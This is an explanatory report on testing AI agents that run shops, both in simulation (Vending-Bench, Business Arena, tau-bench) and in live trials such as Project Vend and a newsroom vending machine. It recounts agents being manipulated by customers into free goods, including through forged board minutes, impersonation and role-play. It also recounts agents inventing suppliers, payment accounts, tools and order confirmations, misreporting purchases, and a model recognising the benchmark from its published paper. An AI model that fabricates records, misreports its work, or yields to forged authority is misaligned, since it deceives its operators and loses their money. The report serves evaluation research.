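# Moving Tests of AI Agents from Simulation to Real Shops and Physical Tasks

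## What does a simulated agent test consist of, and what changes in the physical world?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, acting over many steps instead of answering once. Developers and outside evaluators test agents by giving them a job and measuring the result. Running a small business is a common choice because it lasts for months, consists of many easy decisions and produces a result measured in money. Most of these evaluations are simulated tests, in which software produces the customers, suppliers, sales and physical events. Since 2025 some evaluators have also run live tests, in which at least the customers, the markets or the physical objects are real. Much of this work comes from one company, Andon Labs, which writes simulated businesses and also puts agents in charge of real ones. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had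 by then installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies, with agents choosing the stock, prices and suppliers. Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran an office shop, is a similar live test.

An agent that runs a vending machine consists of a language model, which only takes in and produces text, and a harness, which is everything around the model. The harness includes the instructions that describe the job, the tools for sending an email or checking the bank balance, the memory for notes, and the loop that calls the model again after every step. At each step, the harness sends the model the recent history, and the model outputs a tool call, such as an email to a wholesaler. The harness then carries out the call and adds the result to the history. After some weeks of business, the history is longer than the model's context window, which is the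 amount of text it can take into account at one time, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The agent loses access to anything that has dropped out of the window unless it wrote a note. A run is one complete attempt, from the opening balance to the end of the job.

### Vending-Bench, step by step

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) turns this job into a test of what it calls long-term coherence, the ability to keep doing simple things sensibly for a very long time. To isolate this ability, the test makes no single step difficult.

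The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine with twelve slots, and pays a fee of $2 a day. The harness is deliberately simple, because an elaborate one might favour some models over others. It gives the agent the last 30,000 tokens of history and three places to keep notes: a scratchpad, a store it can look up by label, and a database it can search by meaning. The agent can read and write emails, use a search engine, and check its storage room and its balance. It has to instruct a second agent, called a sub-agent, to do the physical work. The sub-agent has tools to stock the machine, collect the cash, set prices and count the remaining stock, and it stands in for the human or robot that a digital manager would need. Each tool call advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours, and one tool ends the day. Each morning the agent gets a notice of what sold and what email arrived.

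The agent buys stock by email. It searches for popular products and for wholesalers near its address, then writes to the wholesalers. These are real companies, but the software generates their replies. Overnight, it looks up real information about the company on the web and has GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write a plausible reply. To place an order, the agent must give the products and quantities, a delivery address and an account to charge. The goods arrive a few days later, and the agent receives an email saying so.

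The customers are a formula. GPT-4o assigns each product three numbers, which the software then keeps: a reference price, a base level of daily sales, and a price elasticity, meaning how strongly sales react when the price moves. Once a day the program computes, for every product in the machine:

sales = base sales × price factor × weekday × month × weather × variety, plus random noise

Read literally, the price factor is 1 + elasticity × (price − reference price) ÷ reference price. As an invented example, suppose a can has a reference price of $2.00, base sales of six a day and an elasticity of −1.5. At $2.50, the price is 25% above the reference, so sales fall by 37.5% to an average of 3.75 cans a day. If the can costs $1.00 wholesale, gross profit drops from $6.00 a day to about $5.63. The program also raises sales for a sunny weekend in June and lowers them for a rainy Monday in February.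 A good range of products increases sales, but too many options can cut them by as much as half. Finally, the program rounds the number of sales and caps it at the stock in the machine.

A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is net worth, which includes cash in hand, cash still in the machine, and unsold goods at their wholesale price. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. A run used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours of real time.

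The best model of early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged $2,217.93, but its worst run ended at $476 with no sales. One person who had never seen the task finished with $844.05 after five hours, though a single attempt is a weak baseline. The failures began the same way. The agent told its sub-agent to restock on the morning of the supplier's expected delivery date, but the goods would not arrive until later that day, so the sub-agent reported an error. The agents then looked for someone to complain to or gave up, where a person would have tried again in the afternoon. In Sonnet's worst run, the agent declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

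A full context window does not explain these breakdowns. Across nine models, Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.167 between the day the window filled up and the day sales stopped, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window than with a smaller one. The trap results partly from how the simulator times its deliveries. A score from such a test always reflects both the agent's ability and the quirks of the software.

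### Version 2 and the current scores

The original test capped the number of messages, so agents ran for different numbers of simulated days, and the longest-lasting model reached day 222. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs every agent for a full simulated year unless it goes bankrupt. The score is now the bank balance at the end of the year, excluding the value of unsold stock, and the agent's instructions include the words "will be judged solely on your bank account balance".

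In Vending-Bench 2, the suppliers have become harder to deal with. Some quote absurd prices or try a bait-and-switch, and even the honest ones start high and expect the agent to bargain. Deliveries come late, a trusted wholesaler can go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. Andon Labs based these problems on its live tests with real vending machines. It also gave the agents better tools for notes and reminders. A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, which is long for an agent test. A May 2026 Andon Labs slide, reproduced by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), lists 2,000 turns for Vending-Bench 2 and at most 175 for the other agent tests on it.

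The main score is an average over five runs. On 15 November 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484.21, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with $15,514.70. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released six days earlier, ranked twelfth with $9,628.48. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) had reported $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $10,537 for Grok 4.7, each from six runs. Both scores fall between those of GPT-6 Astra and Fable.

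The order at the top of Andon Labs' leaderboard is uncertain, because Gemini 4 Carbon's lead of about $970 is smaller than the ± $1,074 listed beside Astra's average. Comparing either model's result with the first version's $2,217.93 is also of little use, since the rules, length and scoring have all changed. Fable's place raises a different problem. During its runs, it recalled from the published paper that every product has an elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. This is simulation awareness, a model's conclusion, right or wrong, that its surroundings are simulated or that it is being tested. Publishing a test in full makes such awareness more likely.

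Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a short description from a research group that tracks AI progress, gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year. The best model makes about a quarter of that. Because the figure estimates what the rules allow, it is useful even if no human has earned that much, but only someone who knows the rules could work it out.

### What a simulator gives the evaluator

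Simulated shops have become more common. *AutoVend* (2026), which tests agents that run vending operations, lists others for online stores, a supermarket and cross-border trade. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Alibaba and Yale, includes the most thorough checks of its own measurements. It puts each agent in charge of an export business with $80,000 of capital for 30 simulated days. Products, supplier offers and lead times come from real Alibaba.com listings, and sixty scripted competitors trade alongside the agent.

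They argue against beginning with a real business because an agent's mistakes can waste someone's money, mislead customers or break the law. Nobody can undo the losses, and the market will have changed by the second attempt. The simulation results support the concern about harm. Of 150 simulated runs, 51% lost money, and the agents that ran on MiniMax M2.5 sold goods without the required permits so often that their simulated fines averaged $51,750 a run.

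The second attempt matters just as much, because agents behave inconsistently. An evaluator can restore the simulated world exactly, but the model may not choose the same words or actions again. A small early difference, such as a slightly larger first order, has growing effects on stock and cash for the rest of the run. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the fifteen models that Pan and colleagues compared, averaged $188,488 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of $66,641, and one run ended below the starting capital.

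How many runs are enough? A test has repeatability to the extent that doing it again under the same conditions gives the same answer. Pan and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models and not from the luck of particular runs. For a single run they obtained 0.626. Averaging over k runs divides the luck by k, which gives

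reliability of a k-run average = k × 0.626 ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × 0.626)

or 0.893 for five runs and 0.944 for ten. They also checked the ranking directly. They split every model's ten runs at random into two halves of five, ranked the models on each half, and repeated this 50,000 times. The two rankings correlated at 0.898 on average, and the same three models came out on top in 98.7% of the splits.

These reliability figures are high, but they depend on the wide spread among the fifteen models, whose averages differed ninefold. Models ranked next to each other are harder to separate. The 95% confidence interval runs from $140,816 to $236,160 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from $135,113 to $202,620 for GPT-5.6 Sol, in second place. Ten runs are enough to identify the leading group but not to rank the models within it. Luck accounted for more than a third of the variation in single runs of the simulation,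 which is a concern for live tests because a real shop can't be reset and run again.

Because evaluators write the simulated world, they can also investigate what results were possible in it. Pan and colleagues programmed complete trading strategies that use only the information available to the agents, and the strongest earned $436,195, more than twice the best model's average. This is only a lower bound on the best possible result, since a better strategy may exist, but it shows that the models earned far less than they could have. When a real shop makes $500 in a month, nobody can tell whether a perfect manager would have made $600 or $6,000.

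The same control lets the designers check whether the score rewards the right behavior. Pan and colleagues changed only the pricing rule and held everything else fixed. Prices that followed costs, competitors and sales led to a final worth of $144,069. A constant extreme markup led to $93,806 with 48 orders, and selling near purchase cost led to $35,697 with 573 orders. If the extreme markup had won, the score would have rewarded exploiting a flaw in the arena's demand formula. The evaluator can also save the state of the market and the agent's files and context mid-run, then reload them with another model in control, so that both models face the same difficult moment with the same history.

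Some simulators do not reset to exactly the same conditions. Agents in Vending-Bench search the live web, and in the original version the suppliers' replies also used live web results. An agent tested in 2026 therefore deals with slightly different wholesalers than one tested in 2025, even if the code is identical.

### Four places where simulation and reality can differ

Repeatability is the agreement between runs of a test, while external validity is whether a result holds outside the test. A simulator can be highly repeatable and still have little external validity. The 0.944 from Business Arena applies to one simulated world with one random seed, and Pan and colleagues treat its stability across other simulated markets as a separate question that would need new runs. Whether the ranking would hold with real buyers is a larger question. Agents that multiply $500 thirtyfold in Vending-Bench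 2 have no such record with real money. The page for Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a live test with a different task, showed all fifteen businesses at a loss in early December 2026.

Robotics has dealt with this problem for longer. Engineers train a robot's controller in a simulator, where falls are free, and then watch it do worse on a real floor. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, argue that people who build language-model agents are rediscovering the same difficulty piece by piece and should take over the vocabulary that exists. They define the simulation-to-reality gap of an agent as a subtraction:

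gap = score in simulation − score in reality

with the same measure of success on both sides. To find where the gap comes from, they use the standard description of a decision problem, the Markov decision process. In that description an agent observes something, acts, the world moves to a new state, and a reward says how good the outcome was. The simulator can be wrong at any of the four points.

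**What the agent observes.** In Vending-Bench, the inventory tool returns the true number of cans. In an office, someone may take a can without paying or the restocker may miscount, so the agent's record no longer matches the shelf. Requests also vary more. Liu and colleagues give the example of language. When the request came in Chinese instead of English, GPT-5's tool-call error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models mostly understood the request and picked the right tool, but then filled in a value in Chinese where the software expected English. A shop agent making this mistake would know which drink the customer wanted but enter a product name that the wholesaler's order form rejects. The experiment compared two sets of software tests, so the figures show how sensitive agents are to such a change, not how often it occurs with real customers.

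When the simulated sub-agent sets a price, the price changes immediately. On a real machine, a person has to open it and change the label, and that person may come late, forget the label, or load crisps into the chocolate slot. Robotics terms for such problems include delay and uncertain execution. For language-model agents, Liu and colleagues instead emphasize confusing sets of tools, such as two ordering functions with nearly the same name, only one of which works. An agent running a software-only business will mostly face confusing tools, while one running a vending machine will face both kinds of problem. Human help also makes performance harder to measure. At its real machines, Andon Labs did restocking and some of the ordering for a fee when an agent asked. An intervention is any act by the test's human operators that changes what the agent does or what results from it. Evaluators who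 don't record interventions can't tell afterwards whether a score reflects the agent's performance or the operators' help.

**How the world changes.** A simulator also has to model what happens after the agent's action goes through as intended. The demand formula includes price, weekday, month, weather and variety, but not an all-hands meeting that empties the office for two days, or a customer who tells a whole team that she talked the agent into a free sample. Liu and colleagues write mainly about technical failures, such as a service that times out or returns half of its data, and recommend that evaluators inject these at random so that an agent has to notice and recover. Vending-Bench 2 does this for a shop with late deliveries and failing suppliers. This method covers only the kinds of trouble that a designer has thought of.

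**How success is scored.** The original Vending-Bench counted unsold goods at their wholesale price, and the Sonnet run with the highest net worth reached it by accumulating stock. Of the ten runs by the two strongest models, only one finished with more cash than it started with. A shopkeeper would not consider a pile of ageing snacks a success, and the second version stopped counting stock. The score still leaves out model fees. According to Andon Labs, these come to about $810 per simulated year for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting them shrinks Astra's lead over Sol from about $1,090 to about $380. The year-end bank balance also leaves out other things an owner would care about, such as the hours spent restocking the machine, customers who do not come back, and suppliers who learn that the agent lied to them.

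The four kinds of difference are hard to separate because one can cause another. When a restocker comes two days late, the failed action leaves slots empty, which lowers sales and the balance. An evaluator can rerun a simulated year without the delay to see how much of the loss it caused, but in a live shop has only the final balance and a log. The gap is also hard to calculate for a live shop, because the subtraction requires the same measure in both settings. A year's balance from a simulated machine on a San Francisco street isn't comparable to a few months of sales to the staff of an AI company, some of whom are trying to talk the machine into a discount.

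## What happened when a simulated shop test was moved to real shops?

Andon Labs moved its vending test into a real office in the spring of 2025, soon after publishing Vending-Bench. Its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, expected vandals to wreck a machine in a public place, so they asked Anthropic, already a customer for their safety evaluations, for space in its San Francisco office. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, they recalled reusing the Vending-Bench code almost unchanged, replacing the simulated parts, such as the sales, and having a first version in about three days. They later partly regretted reusing the code because it made the agent hard to restart.

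The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. In this first phase, described in Anthropic's report *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month under the name Claudius. Its instructions were to make a profit, with a warning that a balance below zero meant bankruptcy. It could hire Andon Labs' staff by the hour for physical work and ask them questions for free. Most of the harness resembled the simulation's, including web search, an email tool and a place for notes.

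| Part of the test | Vending-Bench | Project Vend, phase one |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | A demand formula | Anthropic employees, who could also write to the agent |
| Goods | Entries in the software | Snacks, drinks and special orders |
| Payments | Computed once a day | Real money, by card or through the payment app Venmo |
| Restocking | A sub-agent | Andon Labs employees |
| Wholesalers | GPT-4o, writing their replies | Andon Labs, without the agent's knowledge |
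| Email | Simulated | Still simulated, with no way to send a real message |
| Bank account | A number in the software | A number in Andon Labs' database, based on what customers paid |

The shop now had real customers, but its supply side was still largely staged. Claudius could find two real sellers of Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, by searching the web, but it could not email them. Phase one therefore gave no evidence on whether an agent can get a stranger to sell it anything. Andon Labs also checked large purchases, which ruled out the most expensive mistakes. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, an interview from the summer of 2025, Backlund said that the team was lenient but would not buy, for example, a $6,000 metal cube for an agent that someone had tricked into trying to buy one.

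In the same interview, Backlund said that by far the biggest change from the simulation was that customers could chat with the agent. A customer in Vending-Bench can only buy or not buy, but Anthropic's employees could write to Claudius on Slack, a workplace chat app, to ask for products or report a problem. Backlund had expected the agent to study its sales data, buy more of what sold and try out new snacks. Instead, orders for strange specialty items, which nobody had designed the shop to handle, came to dominate. Petersson had wanted the agent to act like an entrepreneur, who hears a request and waits to see whether five other people want the same thing, but it acted like an assistant and fetched whatever anyone asked for. The move had changed the task from managing stock to dealing with people, so the two shops' results would be hard to compare even if they sold the same drinks at the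 same prices.

### A month at Anthropic

The shop lost money. The steepest drop in its net worth came from tungsten cubes, which are small, very heavy blocks of metal. One employee asked for a cube as a joke, and others then asked for them too. Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, bought a lot of them, and offered them for less than it had paid.

Other mistakes were cheaper but similar. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, and Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price in response to demand only once, for a Sumo Citrus, from $2.50 to $2.95. It kept charging $3.00 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to it had the same drink for free. For a while, it told people to pay into a Venmo account it had made up. Employees talked it into discount codes and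 got a few items free, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic employees 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed that this was a problem and announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

The agent did some things well. It found suppliers quickly, took up an employee's suggestion to sell specialty items by pre-order, and refused to supply harmful goods to people who were trying to make it misbehave. Anthropic blamed the losses partly on a harness with too few business tools and partly on the model's training as a helpful assistant. A month with one model and one harness can't separate these two causes, but the second fits the pattern of the mistakes. A discount immediately pleases the customer in the conversation, where nobody argues for the shop's profit, and the loss appears only later as a slightly smaller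 balance.

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real Andon Labs employee corrected it, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning, it promised to deliver products to customers itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and the agent tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then worked out that the date was 1 April. Its notes described an invented meeting with security, where it was supposedly told that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave the employees this explanation and went back to running the shop.

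Neither company knows what caused this. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that Claudius had been writing him formal business letters and complained of unprofessional conduct when he sent brief replies on Slack. Petersson added that Claudius's idea that it was human spread from that conversation to its conversations with customers. He guessed that it recovered because the meeting notes it invented happened to be the right text to cancel the effect of everything before them. Anthropic mentioned that the set-up was somewhat deceptive. For instance, Claudius had been told it was using email when its messages were going through Slack, and it had discovered some of these discrepancies. If these discrepancies contributed, the mix of real and simulated parts was part of the problem, since neither a consistent simulation nor an ordinary business would contain them. But the episode happened once,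 and nobody could replay it to find out.

### Seven machines and a great deal of help

Later results make it less likely that one model's bad month was just bad luck. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) states that no agent had made a meaningful profit by the end of August 2025, even though the company's staff intervened regularly. By then, Andon Labs had tried six models on its seven machines, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales, or roughly $2,000 a machine.

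Much of this help came as reminders from staff, and sometimes from well-meaning customers, to keep the profit goal in mind and consider whether a plan was feasible. Andon Labs found that these reminders could get an agent back on track. In one case, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 declared a Happy Hour and sold everything for $1, including special orders, and accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also offered $50 of store credit for $1. When a customer asked for a thousand of these credits, the agent agreed to give him $50,000 of credit and let him pay the $1,000 bill out of that credit.

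Someone then asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable. The agent calculated that it had promised goods costing about $493,345 against $40 of revenue, asked Andon Labs for guidance, and cancelled the orders. The day's score depends on which promises count, which a simulator's rules would specify before the run starts. Andon Labs put the loss from the credit deal at $49,000, but an evaluator could also defend a loss of nearly half a million dollars, or almost none.

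Human review stopped other mistakes before they cost anything. A customer who pretended to have a million dollars asked for new language-processing algorithms, and the agent drafted an email to MIT about licensing some. The harness identified people only by their Slack names, so other customers made a profile identical to that of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded the agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. A person still had to approve every purchase, so no order went out. These reviews were also interventions, so the shop's financial results partly reflect the reviewers' judgment.

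The customers were also unusual. Staff at AI companies tried to trick the agents several times a day at each site. Andon Labs valued this as free safety testing and accepted that it made the test less realistic. Its founders disagreed about how much less when they spoke to The Cognitive Revolution. Petersson thought a machine at an AI lab was probably less realistic than the simulation, because buyers who did not know that an AI ran the machine would behave more like the demand formula. Backlund expected people to mess with any AI agent they could chat with, anywhere. Both may be right, but about different shops. Few customers would argue with a machine that only sells cans, but more would argue with one that takes requests by chat.

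### Phase two: a better shop with no single cause

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025), the report on the second phase, described a much healthier business. Weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, and the shop had expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to offices in New York and London. The agent now reliably found products, set prices that left a margin, and completed sales.

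The agent's model, tools, instructions and structure had all changed by then. Claude Sonnet 4.0 replaced Sonnet 3.7, and Sonnet 4.5 later replaced Sonnet 4.0. The agent could now look up its dealings with customers and suppliers in a customer database, and its inventory always showed what each item had cost. It could check prices in a web browser, set itself reminders, and send payment links so that customers paid before it ordered. New instructions told it to research a requested product's price and delivery time before promising either. Andon Labs also split the agent into parallel branches with some shared memory, because a single agent had been switching between about ten Slack conversations at once.

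Claudius also had two new colleagues. Clothius designed and sold T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, and Seymour Cash was a CEO agent meant to keep Claudius focused on money. After Seymour Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways fell by half. From these figures alone, one might conclude that a strict manager solved the problem.

The rest of the record doesn't support that. Seymour Cash, the CEO agent, turned down more than a hundred requests from Claudius to go easy on a customer, but it approved about eight times as many. Some of the generosity had shifted to refunds, which tripled, and store credits, which doubled, and the shop gave up all the revenue on those sales. In a message announcing a $15,000 sales target for the quarter, Seymour also got the remaining gap wrong by about $64. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money in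 spite of its CEO. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared its weaknesses, and Backlund recalled that they argued until they agreed. Seymour would insist on margins, Claudius would describe a customer's difficult situation, and Seymour would make an exception.

Anthropic gives more credit to the instruction to follow procedures. An agent that looks up the cost of a tungsten cube before quoting a price is less likely to sell it at a loss. But the procedure relied on the new research tools, and the newer models may have followed it better than Sonnet 3.7 would have. Another possible explanation for the profit on some of the cubes is that Andon Labs had bought a laser etching machine and no longer needed an outside firm to put logos on them.

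The customers had changed too. Anthropic noticed that its employees had grown tired of pressing for deals and that attempts to break the agent had slowed down. This alone could make the agent's results look much better. As an invented example, suppose employees asked for ten discounts a day in spring and two a day in autumn. An agent that granted every request would show an 80% fall in discounts without having improved. The discount figure is therefore weak evidence about the agent without a count of requests, which Anthropic did not publish. Vending-Bench avoids this problem because its demand comes from a formula, not from people who can lose interest.

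The two companies kept adjusting the set-up throughout, so there is no single date for a before-and-after comparison. Separating the effects of the new model and the new tools would mean running the old model with the new tools, then the new model with the old tools. In an office this would take months, and the staff would meanwhile be learning the agent's weaknesses.

### The newsroom

In November 2025, Anthropic put a machine in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom to get new opponents for the agent. Reporters tried the phase-one set-up and then the phase-two one. Joanna Stern, who served as the machine's attendant, described the test in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025), which the Greek news site To Vima republished. The machine was a cabinet with a fridge attached. It had no locks or sensors, so the agent had only the information that Stern logged and that people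 gave it.

The first version, on Sonnet 3.7, enforced its rules while only a handful of people could write to it. Then the newspaper let nearly 70 journalists into the Slack channel. One reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day when everything would be free. A colleague cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and all prices dropped to zero. The agent also approved purchases of a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newspaper returned the PlayStation.

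Wilkins reports in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine* that people approved the agent's orders at the start of the trial, but later it could spend up to $80 without approval. The trial's most famous purchase, a PlayStation, costs several times that, so a person presumably approved it.

After a week the newsroom received the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. At first it refused price cuts and special requests. Then the reporter with the Soviet story came back with a forged document about the company's legal purpose and forged board minutes suspending the CEO's authority and all sales for profit. Claudius passed them on, the two agents discussed them, and Seymour Cash accepted the board's decision, so everything was free again.

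The trial is the closest Project Vend came to a controlled comparison, and it weakens the case that phase two had fixed the agent. A set-up that was keeping Anthropic's shop from losing money failed within two weeks when its customers were determined to break it. The customers seem to have mattered at least as much as the software. However, the trial did not compare the two versions fairly, because the second faced reporters who had already practised on the first.

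Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent may have broken down because its context window filled up. This doesn't fit well with Vending-Bench, where Backlund and Petersson found almost no relation between a full window and the day sales stopped. A better explanation may be that the content of a long conversation misleads the agent well before the window is full. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that Claude usually withstood a trick that took one or two messages, but believed the story in every case he could recall where someone built it up over ten messages or more. Neither explanation fits the forged minutes very well, because they were a single, plausible-looking document that the agent had no way of checking against anything outside the chat.

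By 2026 the live machines were apparently doing much better. Backlund and Petersson came to consider vending machines too easy, and Petersson said in a talk that year that the machines had become workable about six months after the start. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes him doubting that humans could do much better. Petersson gave no figures, and he runs the company that sells these tests.

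Lichtenberg also described a trial that gives some independent support. About 25 editors and reporters at *Fortune* asked an Andon Labs agent named Vendo to buy supplies for a conference and tried to trick it. Vendo refused to buy firearms and turned down a request backed by a forged letter from the hotel, the kind of document that had brought down Seymour Cash. But it could not keep up with dozens of simultaneous requests. It lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It ordered everything in a rush the night before, and the supplies arrived just in time.

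### Which failures had already appeared in simulation?

Vendo's false notes resemble an error in Vending-Bench, where agents treated orders as delivered before the goods had arrived. In both settings, the agent's information about its stock and orders became inaccurate, and it based later decisions on those errors. Underpricing had also appeared in the simulation, where GPT-4o mini sold more items than the human player but kept its net worth down by charging too little. GPT-4o mini made this mistake without being persuaded, whereas customers often talked Claudius into it.

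The agents' breakdowns in language carried over most closely from simulation to the real shops. In one simulated run, Claude 3.5 Haiku believed that a supplier had cheated it. It sent daily demands, shortened its deadline from 30 days to one second and threatened "total nuclear legal intervention". Months later, customers in one of the live shops were asking for refunds that only Andon Labs' staff could issue, and the staff had not replied for some time. The CEO agent filled its reasoning with capital letters about a nuclear payment apocalypse. Claudius's emails to Anthropic's security team also resemble the simulated Sonnet's report to the FBI. The odd recovery of 1 April has a precedent in simulation too. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up on its simulated business, and hundreds of messages later it began writing about itself as a character in a story. The character noticed the date on a delivery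 email, and the agent went back to restocking and made some sales.

In Vending-Bench, every model on average stopped selling before its run was over, but none of the accounts of live machines describes an agent that gave up for good. Newer models may explain part of this difference. Customers may explain the rest, because they keep giving the agent concrete things to do, whereas an idle agent in the simulation kept receiving the same automatic reminder to continue its mission. Petersson thought this repetition might have contributed to the breakdowns. The live agents got into similar trouble when left to themselves. Claudius and Seymour Cash sometimes chatted through the night, and by morning they were congratulating each other on "eternal transcendence". Petersson told Latent Space that this happens because, after hours of chatting, the context holds mostly the agents' own words and little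 from outside.

Most of the new failures began when a person said something to the agent. No customer in Vending-Bench could ask for a discount, impersonate a colleague or forge board minutes. Claudius organized a vote on what to name its CEO, and when one employee claimed to speak for all 164,000 Apple staff, it added that many votes to the count. Another employee convinced it that the vote was to choose the CEO, and briefly held the job.

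Agents also made things up when people questioned them. When an Andon Labs founder asked a GPT-5 agent how it placed orders on Amazon, it described a tool it did not have. When the founder pressed further, it gave the tool a name and a list of inputs. An agent running on the smaller open model gpt-oss-20b invented a pricing team, and then names for its four members. When Claudius was asked for proof of an order it had never placed, it emailed itself a fake confirmation and forwarded it. Agents in Vending-Bench could have made similar false statements, but nobody there had the job of asking follow-up questions.

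Real shops also raised legal problems that the simulation had not. An Anthropic engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A simulated shop contains only the laws that its designers write into it, and the designers of a vending test would have had little reason to include a ban on onion contracts.

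## How well do simulated customers stand in for real ones?

Vending-Bench simulates customers with a formula, so they cannot talk, but most of the new failures in the real shops began with something a customer said. An obvious fix is to have a language model play the customer and chat with the agent. Many tests of customer-service agents already do this, and since 2025 several research groups have checked how closely these simulated customers resemble people.

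The test researchers have studied most is τ-bench, which has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. For each task, the designers write a private instruction for the simulated customer. In one airline task, the customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day, and should ask the agent to cancel and rebook if a change is impossible. The agent can't see this goal and has to discover it through conversation. The instruction also gives an account name and a persona, in this case just an order to be concise. The agent has tools for looking up and cancelling bookings, and rules to follow, such as a ban on changing basic economy tickets. The two models write to each other in turn until the simulated customer outputs a stop marker to signal that its business is finished. Software then compares the company's database with the one correct final state and checks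 that the agent's replies contained the required information.

If the simulated customer stops too early, the agent fails on a request it never received. If the customer gives its fallback plan in the first message, the agent has little left to find out. A one-word persona leaves most of the customer's manner to the defaults of the model playing the part, and developers have trained these models to write complete, courteous, well-organised text. The model can see the whole request, whereas a person half remembers it, and the model loses nothing if the agent makes a mistake.

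*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones in ordinary chatbot conversations. Real users mentioned 56% of what they wanted in their first message, while GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, playing users, mentioned 70–77%. Real users needed a median of 34 words for each part of a request, while GPT-5.6 Sol needed 83. Simulated customers like these make an agent's job easier. When *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) added impatience, digressions, half-finished messages and impossible requests, even the best agents did significantly worse.

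### Replacing the simulated customer with people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran all 165 τ-bench tasks with human customers. They recruited 451 US residents aged 18 to 80 through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and divided them into three groups so that three different people attempted each task. Each participant read the customer's instruction, chatted with an agent running on GPT-5.2 and filled in a survey. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent. Eighteen of the models were proprietary, nine were open, and four had been fine-tuned to imitate users or other people.

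To compare behaviour, Zhou and colleagues counted features of the customers' messages in four areas: style, how much information each message gives, how customers ask for or express uncertainty about things, and how they react when something goes wrong. For each feature they computed

similarity = 100 × 2 × the smaller value ÷ (human value + simulator value)

so that 100 means a perfect match. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a similarity of about 48. Other differences were just as plain:

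| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a politeness marker | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to another plan or request | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one transcript, a person returning an air purifier typed only a name and ZIP code when asked for them, was not sure which order it was, and took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, took three turns, wrote in full sentences and thanked the agent at the end. In an airline task, the agent opened a booking that didn't match the trip. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" and repeated it, while GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to the mismatched booking anyway. Of the four areas, reactions to errors are measured least reliably, because the counts come from matching word lists against every message, including those where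 the agent had done nothing wrong.

Zhou and colleagues averaged the four behaviour scores and two others to produce the User-Sim Index. One of the added scores compares the agent's success rates with people and with simulated customers, with tasks sorted into five levels of difficulty. The other compares survey answers. One group of people scored 92.7 on the index when compared with the other groups. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and the worst, one of the four specialised models, scored 46.9. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers better. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

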